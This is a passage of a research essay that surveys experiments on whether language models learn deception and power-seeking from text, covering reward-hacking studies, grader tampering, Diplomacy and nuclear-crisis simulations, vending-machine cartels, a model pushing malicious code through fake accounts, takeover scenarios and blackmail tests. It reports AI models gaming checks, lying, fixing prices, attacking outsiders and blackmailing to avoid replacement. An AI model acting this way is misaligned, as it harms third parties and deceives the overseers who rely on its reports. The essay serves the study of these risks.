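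*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) found that some models handled grammars of a few hundred words well, but performance fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand words needed for a human language.

Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*, compared two ways of giving a model grammar rules for translation. They used Xibe, which about 30,000 people speak in north-west China, and Chintang, which about 5,000 speak in Nepal. One prompt contained a dictionary and every grammar rule that applied to the sentence. The other set out the same rules as steps, from single words to phrases to the whole sentence, with blanks for the model to fill in. Another model scored the translations out of 100. On Chintang, the steps raised the score of Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, from 43 to 65, and that of the smaller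 Qwen3-8B from 24 to 46. The gains on Xibe were smaller.

The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the steps, because they also included linguists' prior analysis of how the words in that particular sentence related to each other, which the bare rules did not. When Pei and colleagues trained models to write the steps themselves, the benefit nearly vanished, and Qwen3-8B scored only 26 on Chintang. The models soon learned the format of an analysis but often got the content wrong.

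A typical history of a coup is closer to the explanations than to the examples. A historian may write that a junta fell because it had neglected the navy, which is a kind of rule. A plotter in another country would have to work out whether the navy matters there before using it, and nobody has done that analysis in advance.

### Training on documents about cheating

A prompt can hold a few books at most, whereas pretraining text includes a vast number of accounts. Developers can't repeat pretraining every time they want to know what a model learned from one kind of account, so researchers use a method that takes less compute, called synthetic document training. They choose some claims and have a language model write thousands of documents that present those claims as true, in the style of ordinary pretraining text. They then train an existing model on the documents. If it behaves differently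 from a copy trained on other documents, the difference in content is probably the cause.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that used this method. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the developers didn't intend. One set of documents described a fictional world in which Claude always does this when it can, and the other described a world in which it never does. Neither set contained a demonstration. The researchers then gave the models tasks where they could cut corners, such as writing a persuasive product review, which a model could do by exaggerating.

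| Model | Cheating before the documents | After documents in which Claude cheats | After documents in which it never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Merely reading about how Claude behaves therefore changed how these models behaved, although one mid-sized model did not cheat more after the first set of documents. But the documents changed what the models tended to do rather than teaching them a new skill, since a model that can write a product review can already exaggerate one.

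The closest thing to a test of new ability was a programming task in which a model could tamper with the code that graded its work. A Haiku model trained on documents about Claude cheating tried this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set of documents. It was also the only model to succeed, in 0.03% of cases. Tampering required little new knowledge, because comments in the code pointed out the weakness. The synthetic documents seem to have made the models slightly worse at programming.

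Hu and colleagues then gave the models more realistic further training, the kind that turns a raw model into an assistant. This removed the tampering and nearly all of the extra deception, though some milder effects remained. The text about Claude cheating had also been unnaturally concentrated, with roughly 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) all at the end of training. A model trained on the same claims scattered through ordinary text would probably change less.

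In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested how reading about a behaviour affects a model that later practises it. They trained Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking and presented it as a legitimate way to help developers find weaknesses. They then gave it reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which a correct solution would fail. Models that had read the documents learned to cheat faster and more reliably, and nearly all of them were cheating after 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps. But the models that learned to cheat without reading the documents ended up cheating just as often, close to 100% of the time.

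Jose and Stastny think the documents helped both by supplying facts about cheating and by making it seem acceptable. The second effect may have mattered more, since the prompt already gave all the models hints about the available cheats. The models needed less practice after reading the documents, but they still needed some. Such reading would be valuable to an AI that could practise only a little, but it wouldn't help much with a step that the AI had to get right the first time.

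Models that learn to cheat at programming can start misbehaving in unrelated situations, for instance by framing a colleague in a simulated office. Jose and Stastny mainly hoped to prevent this by training models on documents that present cheating as acceptable. The models then described cheating favourably and defended that view in debates, but once they had learned to cheat, they misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, their misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Telling the model in the prompt during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in this case did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

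In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link cheating with a habit of judging actions by their consequences, two things the model had not connected before. This time, when the model learned to cheat, it also picked up the habit. They concluded that documents on this scale can create a new association but do not easily override one that pretraining has already established. They tested only one model, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might do more. Still, what a model says after reading something does not reliably predict how it will act.

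Models can also learn to cheat from worked examples. *Countdown-Code* found that they can pick up reward hacking by accident when as little as 1% of the examples they train on contain it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* more clearly separated the ability to cheat from the inclination to do so. It trained models on some kinds of cheating and tested them on others. After training, Alibaba's Qwen models did significantly better at the unfamiliar kinds, but only when someone explicitly asked them to cheat. Like the children who held back in Bandura's experiment, they had learned behavior that they didn't show unprompted.

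### Removing a subject from the training text

Researchers can also test what a model learns from certain text by removing that text from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small language models from scratch, leaving out documents about hazardous biology for some of them. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

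O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Anyone could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, though they matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

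The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning the missing subject after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about it. Methods that suppress knowledge after a model has acquired it usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make the models even more ignorant by adding documents with false biology. This did not clearly help, and further training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

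But the filtered models could still understand and use the missing information when it was supplied. O'Brien and colleagues tested them on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. None of this measured practical skill, since nobody asked a model to plan or troubleshoot an experiment. The results show that models get specialised declarative knowledge from specialised text, which few people doubted, and that this knowledge is hard to replace quickly except by looking it up.

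Filtering has worked less well on tendencies, such as producing toxic language or trying to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

Knowledge of power grabs is much more widespread than knowledge of virology. To remove it from training data, a filter would have to cut most Roman history, *Macbeth*, and much of the news and business journalism. The resulting model would be a poor history tutor and would probably be worse at noticing when a user was plotting something. Developers could more easily remove only handbooks and detailed case studies. This might leave real gaps in the model's knowledge, but an AI with web access could fill them within seconds by searching. Developers who monitor their systems could see those searches, so a narrow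 filter might be more useful for revealing an AI's interest in power grabs than for keeping it ignorant of them.

### Knowing a method and following it

Language models can describe a method without following it. *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) measured this gap using the decision methods of well-known investors. Warren Buffett, for example, first asks whether he understands a business, and he has said that he doesn't understand drug companies. A model applying his method to a drug company should therefore reject it immediately. If the model goes on to discuss the share price, it has failed to follow the method, however well it describes Buffett's other criteria.

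Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.93 out of 1 for reconstructing such methods when its answers were marked as a whole. When Chen and Qu checked each step separately, the leading models scored about 0.77, and only 0.57 to 0.62 for applying a method to a new scenario. Whole-answer marking had given credit for fluent writing. These are preliminary results from four models, with automated marking that Chen and Qu consider imperfect. But the task closely resembles learning from a successful plotter's memoirs, and the models were better at retelling a method than at using it.

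Written advice can still help a great deal. Developers often give AI agents guides written by human experts for specialised work. *Think with Skills* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) cites results from a test called SkillsBench, in which such guides raised the share of tasks that agents completed by 16.2 percentage points on average. Zhou and colleagues tried to get more out of the same guides, using an open model with 35 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

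| How the model used the guides | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Read them and started work | 35% |
| First wrote a detailed plan for the task | 45% |
| Also trained on worked examples of planning and carrying out tasks | 60% |
| Also practised with reinforcement learning | 62% |

To write a plan, the model had to work out what each piece of advice meant for the task, what had to happen first and how to check the result. Writing plans raised its score by 10 points without any training. The next 15 points are harder to interpret, because the worked examples showed successful work as well as good plans, and Zhou and colleagues did not test the two separately. The small gain from practice doesn't show that practice is unimportant, because the stronger model that wrote the examples completed 62% of the same tasks, and by then the model had almost caught up with it.

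How much a guide helps also depends on the model using it. Dong, Zhao and Xu (2026), in *From Execution to Capability*, compared a model's successful and failed attempts at scientific programming and turned the differences into written procedures. With these procedures in the prompt, a model with 27 billion parameters solved 21% of 80 problems, up from 15%. A model with 9 billion parameters solved 9% with or without them.

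The smaller model could benefit indirectly. Dong and colleagues had the larger model write solutions while it could see the procedures, then trained the smaller one on those solutions. The smaller model then solved 20% of the problems without seeing the procedures, compared with 14% when it was trained on solutions the larger model had written without them. The written advice therefore contained something useful that the smaller model could not extract on its own. However, much of the improvement was on problems the researchers had used to develop the method. On the 30 problems they had set aside, the smaller model solved three after the first kind of training and two after the second.

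Even strong models have trouble with dense, unfamiliar text. In *From Context to Skills*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used tasks that a model can solve only by learning from a long document in the prompt. GPT-5.1 solved 21.1% of them, counting an answer as correct only if every part was right. The researchers then had copies of a model study each document. One wrote questions about it, another answered them, and a third marked the answers. The copies then turned the mistakes into notes on the document's rules and procedures. With these notes, GPT-5.1 solved 25.8%. Newer models would presumably do better on these tasks and the others described here.

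This is much like the exercise Machiavelli admired in Philopoemen, who questioned his friends about imaginary battles. An AI could study a history of coups in the same way, without contacting any officers. But the copy of the AI that grades the answers has only the book and its own general knowledge. If the historian misunderstood why a garrison commander changed sides, the AI could become more confident in that mistake by questioning itself.

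### Which accounts could a model use?

Examples help a model most when they show both a situation and the response to it, as a sentence paired with its translation does. Court rulings on takeovers sometimes come close to this, but most coup histories describe the response without enough detail about the situation. A model could still learn a lot from these histories about how coups usually unfold, just as Gemini learned vocabulary from grammatical explanations.

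Explicit steps are rarer, but a capable model may be able to write its own. The larger model in Dong and colleagues' study could turn general procedures into working code, and later models will probably need less help. An AI might therefore learn more from a vague history than any model in these experiments could, but it would still need facts about the specific case. Pei and colleagues' models could write a tidy analysis of a Chintang sentence but often got the grammar wrong. Similarly, an AI that knew little about a particular army could write a tidy plan based on false assumptions about who would obey whom.

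Step-by-step instructions are not enough by themselves, either. The militants Kenney studied had detailed instructions but often lacked the practical cunning to use them. Reading can shorten the practice that follows, as it did for Jose and Stastny's models, so an AI would probably gain more from a book about negotiation, which it can also practise, than from one about keeping a conspiracy secret.

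## What do models do in simulated and real contests for advantage?

Language models have taken part in contests where they can gain by deceiving or outmanoeuvring someone. Most were games and simulations, but in one case the targets were real people who had not agreed to take part. These contests show what models do against opponents who resist, but not where the behaviour came from. A model that betrays an ally may have learned to do so from history books. It may also have practised something similar in reinforcement learning, picked up the idea from the prompt, or worked out that betrayal would help it.

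### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Their promises aren't binding, so a good player has to judge whom to trust and when to break an alliance. In 2022 Meta's Cicero became the first program to play the full game at a high human level. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game in an online league.

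Cicero combined a language model trained on messages from tens of thousands of human games with a planning program that had practised against itself, so its success is weak evidence of what reading alone can achieve. The strategic part of the game may not need reading at all. Payne (2026) notes in *AI Arms and Influence* that earlier work had already achieved superhuman play in versions without communication.

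General-purpose models struggled at first to play Diplomacy. In March 2025, *SPIN-Bench* reported that only three of the models it tested could finish even a minimal version of the game. Some strong models could not work out how to attack another power's units to gain territory. By August, Duffy, Paech and colleagues had built software that let any language model play the full game, including negotiation, without special training (*Democratizing Diplomacy*, 2025). Larger models played best, but smaller ones played adequately.

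Special training still helps. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model trained specifically for the version of Diplomacy without negotiation. In each test game, it controlled one power while copies of another program controlled the other six. The programs it faced included Cicero, with the search part of its planning switched off. The model won 22% of these games. A player no better than its opponents would win at most one in seven, or about 14%.

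Duffy and colleagues tested models with no special training for the experiment, but people have been publishing advice on Diplomacy for decades, and the models' training data probably included some of it. Researchers could check whether this mattered by changing the map, the names and some of the rules. If a model then played much worse, it had probably been relying on training text about Diplomacy. Equally good play would mean its skill was more general, though that skill could still have come from text about other negotiations.

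### Nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in a crisis. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's action with a more violent one and told only that model it was an accident.

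Claude won 8 of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. This is weak evidence that Claude was better, since a player with an even chance in each game would win at least 8 out of 12 about one time in five. Deadlines had a more striking effect. Claude won all its games without a deadline and a third with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three quarters with one. But these figures come from only a handful of games of each kind.

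The models readily tried to deceive each other. One reasoned that its opponent "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and a few games ended in strategic nuclear attack. No model gave in or withdrew, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

Payne found support for several classic theories of strategy. Thomas Schelling argued that leaders can make threats credible by limiting their own future choices. Herman Kahn described conflict as a ladder of increasingly violent steps, and Robert Jervis showed how leaders misread their opponents' intentions. Payne also asked whether models would invoke such theories explicitly or only behave in ways that fitted them.

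Neither answer would show that the models had gained skill from reading. A model that mentions Schelling has evidently read about him, but it might have made the same move anyway. Schelling worked out much of his theory by thinking about what sensible opponents would do, and a capable model could do the same. The simulation also gave the models some of the theory. Payne adapted the list of actions from Kahn's ladder, separated signals from actions to study Schelling's ideas, and drew on Jervis in having the models assess their own perceptions. A model that discussed credibility was therefore partly answering the simulation's questions.

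The models' refusal to back down suggests that they weren't simply imitating history. In the Cuban missile crisis, probably the most written-about nuclear crisis, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. A model that copied this example would sometimes have compromised. The models may instead have been imitating thrillers, where compromise makes a dull ending, or responding to a game that one side had to win. Researchers could test the last explanation by telling the models that a peaceful settlement counts as a success for both sides.

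The way a scenario is framed seems to affect how models behave. In a 2024 study cited by Payne, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing strongly affected the models' behavior.

Models from different companies also behave differently. In an earlier study of almost 32,000 decisions in a simple game of cooperation and betrayal, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros found that Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them. The training data for these models probably included many of the same histories, so their different tendencies more likely come from how each company trained them afterwards. But an ability they share, such as working out what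 an opponent believes, could still come from text they were all trained on.

### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has models run simulated businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the main test, in which a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. In a version called Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

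Claude models have repeatedly cheated in these simulations. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.6 and two later models also lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these tactics, Opus 4.8 used only price fixing, and did so less often.

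The other behaviour returned with Claude Fable 5, the next model Andon Labs described. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies, and told a supplier about a cheaper quote that didn't exist. When it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

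In a July 2026 round of a vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. One round isn't enough to tell whether it won because it broke the agreement.

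A model doesn't need to have read about cartels to join one or cheat on one, though these models no doubt had, since cartels feature in a lot of business journalism and many court rulings. Two competing sellers can easily work out that both would earn more if neither cut prices. In economists' simulations, simple pricing programs with no training on text have learned by trial and error to keep prices high. Cheating is also easy to work out, because a seller that charges less than everyone else will sell more.

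The Arena prompt also gave the models a motive to deceive. It told them that they were competing and threatened the less profitable ones with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Running the same contest without the threat would show how much of the deception depended on it. Differences between successive Claude models suggest that later training matters too. Opus 4.8 behaved better than the models before and after it, though it had presumably read roughly as much about frauds and cartels as they had.

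### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well models could hack into a simulated network. The models had internet access, as was usual in these tests, and ran without the normal safeguards against misuse. In 122 runs across several models, UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 actions occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs.

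In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that an outside developer read the code and warned that it was malicious, and that nobody approved it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that the incident caused no real-world harm.

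The set-up partly explains what happened. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a mistake in the instructions put the intended solution off limits, which made the task very hard or even impossible within the rules. The prompt also told the model not to give up if its first approach failed. But nothing in the prompt suggested attacking strangers, and Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

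In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident at AISI with a simulated internet. Mythos 5 had worked from a summary of its earlier progress, so they could edit the summary to see whether its behaviour changed. They made up to 16 changes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 changes, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 trials, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that this would harm a real person. When the summary also told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Evidently, the gap between what models know and what they do can persist even when they know an action is harmful.

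They also tested eight models on 100 other simulated hacking challenges.

| Model | Trials in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret, because in 89% of trials it wrote in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The newer Claude models' low rates are also ambiguous. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that these models held back because they recognised the test.

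The use of fake accounts resembles the xz Utils case of 2024. A newcomer spent about two years winning the trust of the maintainer of a widely used compression tool, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer to share control. The newcomer then hid a back door in the software. Mythos 5's training data very likely included coverage of this, because security researchers and journalists wrote about it at length. Järviniemi and colleagues don't mention xz Utils, though, and the comparison is loose. People used fake accounts to simulate public support long before 2024, and if Mythos 5 was imitating the xz attacker, it left out the two years of useful work that had earned the maintainer's trust.

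Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a different cause. They think training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, though they call their evidence for this "relatively indirect". Mythos 5 often insisted that the maintainer was simulated, but gave reasons that didn't support the claim. For example, it cited a file in the project for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants too. It made the claim more often as the attack went on, although the new evidence counted against it in 18 of 25 replays.

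This may explain why Mythos 5 was willing to attack, but not how it got the idea of using fake accounts. It could have read about them, practised something similar in training, or reasoned that a maintainer is more likely to give in to several people than to one. Searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of past cases would not reliably settle the question, because if a model's stated reasons change to suit what it is already doing, they are poor evidence of where its ideas came from.

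### How to test whether reading makes a difference

The AISI replays changed only the contents of the model's summary. Researchers could vary training text in the same way by training four copies of one model as follows.

| Copy | Extra reading | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| A | Histories of power struggles | None |
| B | Other histories of the same length | None |
| C | Histories of power struggles | Reinforcement learning on contests |
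| D | Other histories of the same length | The same reinforcement learning |

All four models would then play contests that were new to them. If A won more often than B, reading would have helped without practice. If C and D then did equally well, practice would have made up for the missing reading, as it did for Jose and Stastny's models. If C beat D but A did no better than B, the histories would be useful only to a model that could practise, which is roughly what Bandura's theory predicts for a learner who lacks the component skills.

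A fifth copy could be given the same histories as A but with the outcomes swapped, so that the blunders succeed and the sensible plans fail. The vocabulary and the ruthless characters would stay the same. If this copy played as well as A, the benefit couldn't have come from the lessons about what works.

The contests would need new rules and invented names, so that no copy could recall an answer. They also shouldn't resemble a familiar story, as the well-known tests of whether a model will blackmail someone arguably do. But they would have to share some problems with real power struggles, such as working out which of several officials is secretly loyal to someone else. Researchers would also have to tell every copy to win by any means the rules allow. Otherwise a copy that had only become more willing to deceive might look more skilful, a confusion that Bandura avoided by offering rewards.

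The test would take many more games than Payne's. Suppose that two copies play the same opponents and win with probabilities p₁ and p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each copy needs to play about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

games. If reading raised the win rate from 50% to 60%, that would be about 385 games per copy. For an increase to only 55%, it would be about 1,560. Researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, because two models can turn out differently after the same training, as Jose and Stastny's did.

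Parts of this design have precedents. Hu and colleagues compared models that had read different documents, but measured how often the models cheated rather than how well they competed. Marosi and Antal left one kind of situation out of a model's training and then tested the model on it, but only in chess.

A null result would be hard to interpret. Any capable model has already been trained on many accounts of power struggles, so copies A and B would differ only in how many more they were given. If they played equally well, the histories might be useless, or the model might already have learned everything it could from such accounts. A cleaner test would be to train a model from scratch without them, as O'Brien and colleagues did with hazardous biology. But that would mean removing a large part of history and fiction from the training data, and most researchers could afford to do it only with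 a small model. A small model might gain nothing from the histories because it was too weak to use them, like the smaller model in Dong and colleagues' study.

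## Do stories of AI uprisings teach methods, or only how an AI is expected to act?

Histories of coups describe real events, though sometimes inaccurately. No AI has ever overthrown a government, so accounts of AI uprisings are either fiction or forecasts. Language models are trained on many such accounts, which might teach them ways of taking power or only how people expect an AI to behave. Experiments have mostly tested the second possibility.

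### Why fiction is weak evidence about methods

People often argue about AI as if films were historical cases. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complained that mentioning advanced AI usually prompted someone to bring up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. People who knew the films were fiction would still ask whether building a very smart AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if it had happened on another planet. Yudkowsky had made the same mistake, and once protested that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had lost most of his hardware, and then remembered that the character didn't exist.

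Writers choose outcomes that make a good story. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. That may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. So machines in films tend to attack openly, give people time to organise and have a weakness that the hero can find. An AI that took this as evidence might conclude that takeovers are usually open wars and that the machines usually lose. It can't correct for this the way a careful reader of coup histories corrects for failed coups missing from the record, because there have been no real AI takeover attempts to count.

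A novelist also has to pick one outcome and fill in the details, whereas a forecaster can give probabilities to several. If a plot depends on ten independent guesses, each with an even chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is less than one in a thousand. The reader still sees the plan work, because the author controls both sides and makes every guess come true.

Fiction is more reliable about things the writer has seen. A novelist may invent a conspiracy but know from experience how a vain minister responds to flattery. So Hinton's claim that models learn manipulation from novels could be true even if the plots are unrealistic. But the writers of the classic stories about rebellious machines had never seen an AI deceive its makers.

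### Scenarios meant to be realistic

Some writers have tried to describe a takeover that could really happen. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Gwern tried to imagine one AI gaining power very rapidly, using only effects that machine learning researchers already knew about in 2022. The AI Futures Project based its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, on its own forecasts of AI progress. The group tried not to make the scenario depend too heavily on AI being good at manipulation, since it expected much the same future even if AI wasn't.

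*The Terminator* gives a model little more than a character to imitate. The realistic scenarios also explain why a company might overlook a warning sign, or what an AI would lack at a particular stage. A reader could use these explanations to judge whether a step would still work in different circumstances, which is impossible with a bare plot.

The scenarios are well-informed guesses that nobody has tested, and a reader who can't check them independently can't tell which steps are sound. Gwern openly admits in the story that the AI benefits from several strokes of luck, and it also benefits from people who happen not to be watching at the right moment. The scenarios are also public, so the people responsible for stopping an AI can study them, just as rulers can study Luttwak's handbook on coups.

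In Gwern's story, an AI gets an idea of who it is from a web page about Clippy, a rogue AI that wants to make paperclips. It already has its technical skills from other training. The AI notices that Clippy's situation resembles its own and begins to suspect that it might be Clippy. When it does something Clippy would do, it counts this as further evidence, a mistake much like the one Ortega and colleagues found in models that learn from their own choices.

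Citing this as evidence about real AI systems would be an example of Yudkowsky's fallacy, but researchers have since tested the idea on real models.

### Playing the part of an AI

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory of why this might happen. To predict text well, a model has to learn to imitate the people and fictional characters, or personas, who appear in it. Post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a product, then refines one of these personas, the helpful assistant that users talk to. On this theory, one can predict much of what an AI assistant will do from the sort of character the model takes the assistant to be.

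The theory explains some puzzling results. When researchers train a model to write insecure code for users who didn't ask for it, the model may start saying that it wants to harm people. The two behaviors have little technical connection, but someone who secretly sabotages a user's code is more likely to be malicious. If the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, the wider change doesn't occur, because doing what a user asked doesn't suggest malice.

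Because the assistant is an AI, the model may also draw on fictional AIs to portray it. Marks and colleagues mention the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as bad role models. In one example, someone asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and the researchers started its private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was to make paperclips.

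They find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded a wish for paperclips, and they are surely right that the idea came from writing about AI. But the opening phrase required some secret goal, and paperclips are the most famous one for an AI. The answer doesn't show that Claude wanted paperclips, let alone that it knew how to take over the world to make them.

Another example shows the difference between learning a role and learning a skill. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they later told the model that it was Pangolin, it responded in German. It had learned how Pangolin behaves from descriptions alone, but it already knew German. Similar statements could hardly have made it respond in a language it didn't know, such as Kalamang.

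Marks and colleagues similarly argue that a model may try to play a knowledgeable character and still make mistakes, because the character can't know more than the model does. A novelist can say that a character is a brilliant mathematician but can't supply a proof that the novelist is unable to find. Likewise, a model playing a master conspirator has only its own skill at conspiracy.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. Programs that learned Go entirely by playing against themselves pursue a goal very effectively without imitating anybody. As developers use more reinforcement learning, language models might also come to pursue goals unrelated to any character. They saw no clear sign of this during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they think it could happen.

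### Varying what a model reads about AI

If models learn behavior from the AIs described in their training text, changing that text should change how they act. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, the researchers removed most writing about AI, both fiction and non-fiction. The last two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes decisions for one model and behaving well for the other.

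The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. The bad action would help an AI pursue almost any goal of its own, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one situation, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values.

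The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The researchers took the remaining 1,503 questions from textbooks and wrote no documents about them, to test whether any effect would carry over to other situations. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions |
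|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, even on questions they didn't cover. The documents about badly behaved AIs had a small effect on the article questions and none on the others.

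The 45% rate for the model trained on ordinary text is not far from chance. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that picked at random, or always picked the first answer, would choose the bad action 50% of the time. The model may have learned only a vague picture of how an AI assistant would act, rather than a strong tendency to act like a film villain.

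To test whether existing text does harm, removing it is better than adding new documents. Removal cut bad choices by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions, so something in ordinary writing about AI probably makes models behave worse. But the filter flagged more than 9% of the pretraining data, including news and safety research as well as science fiction, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm came from stories.

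All four models then went through the same post-training, on example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. The benefit of the good examples remained afterwards. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model first trained only on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model first trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

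The harm from the bad examples did not last through post-training. Afterwards, the model that had read extra documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one that hadn't. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for later training to suppress. But when they added the bad documents only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

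They also tried using fiction alone, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes decisions. This may be because much of a story is plot and scenery, or because those documents were more like the test questions.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The researchers could afford only one training run for each version, and their post-training didn't include the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. The models were also too weak to work as agents, and they only had to choose between two actions that someone else had thought of.

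### The blackmail tests

In the original test, described by Fortune (2025), Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, notes that Anthropic later tested 16 models and emphasised that the problem wasn't unique to its own. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

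Blackmail took almost no skill in this test, because the emails supplied the secret and the model only had to write a threat. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point of the scenario was to show policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". The test is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use, but it is a good place to look for the influence of stories.

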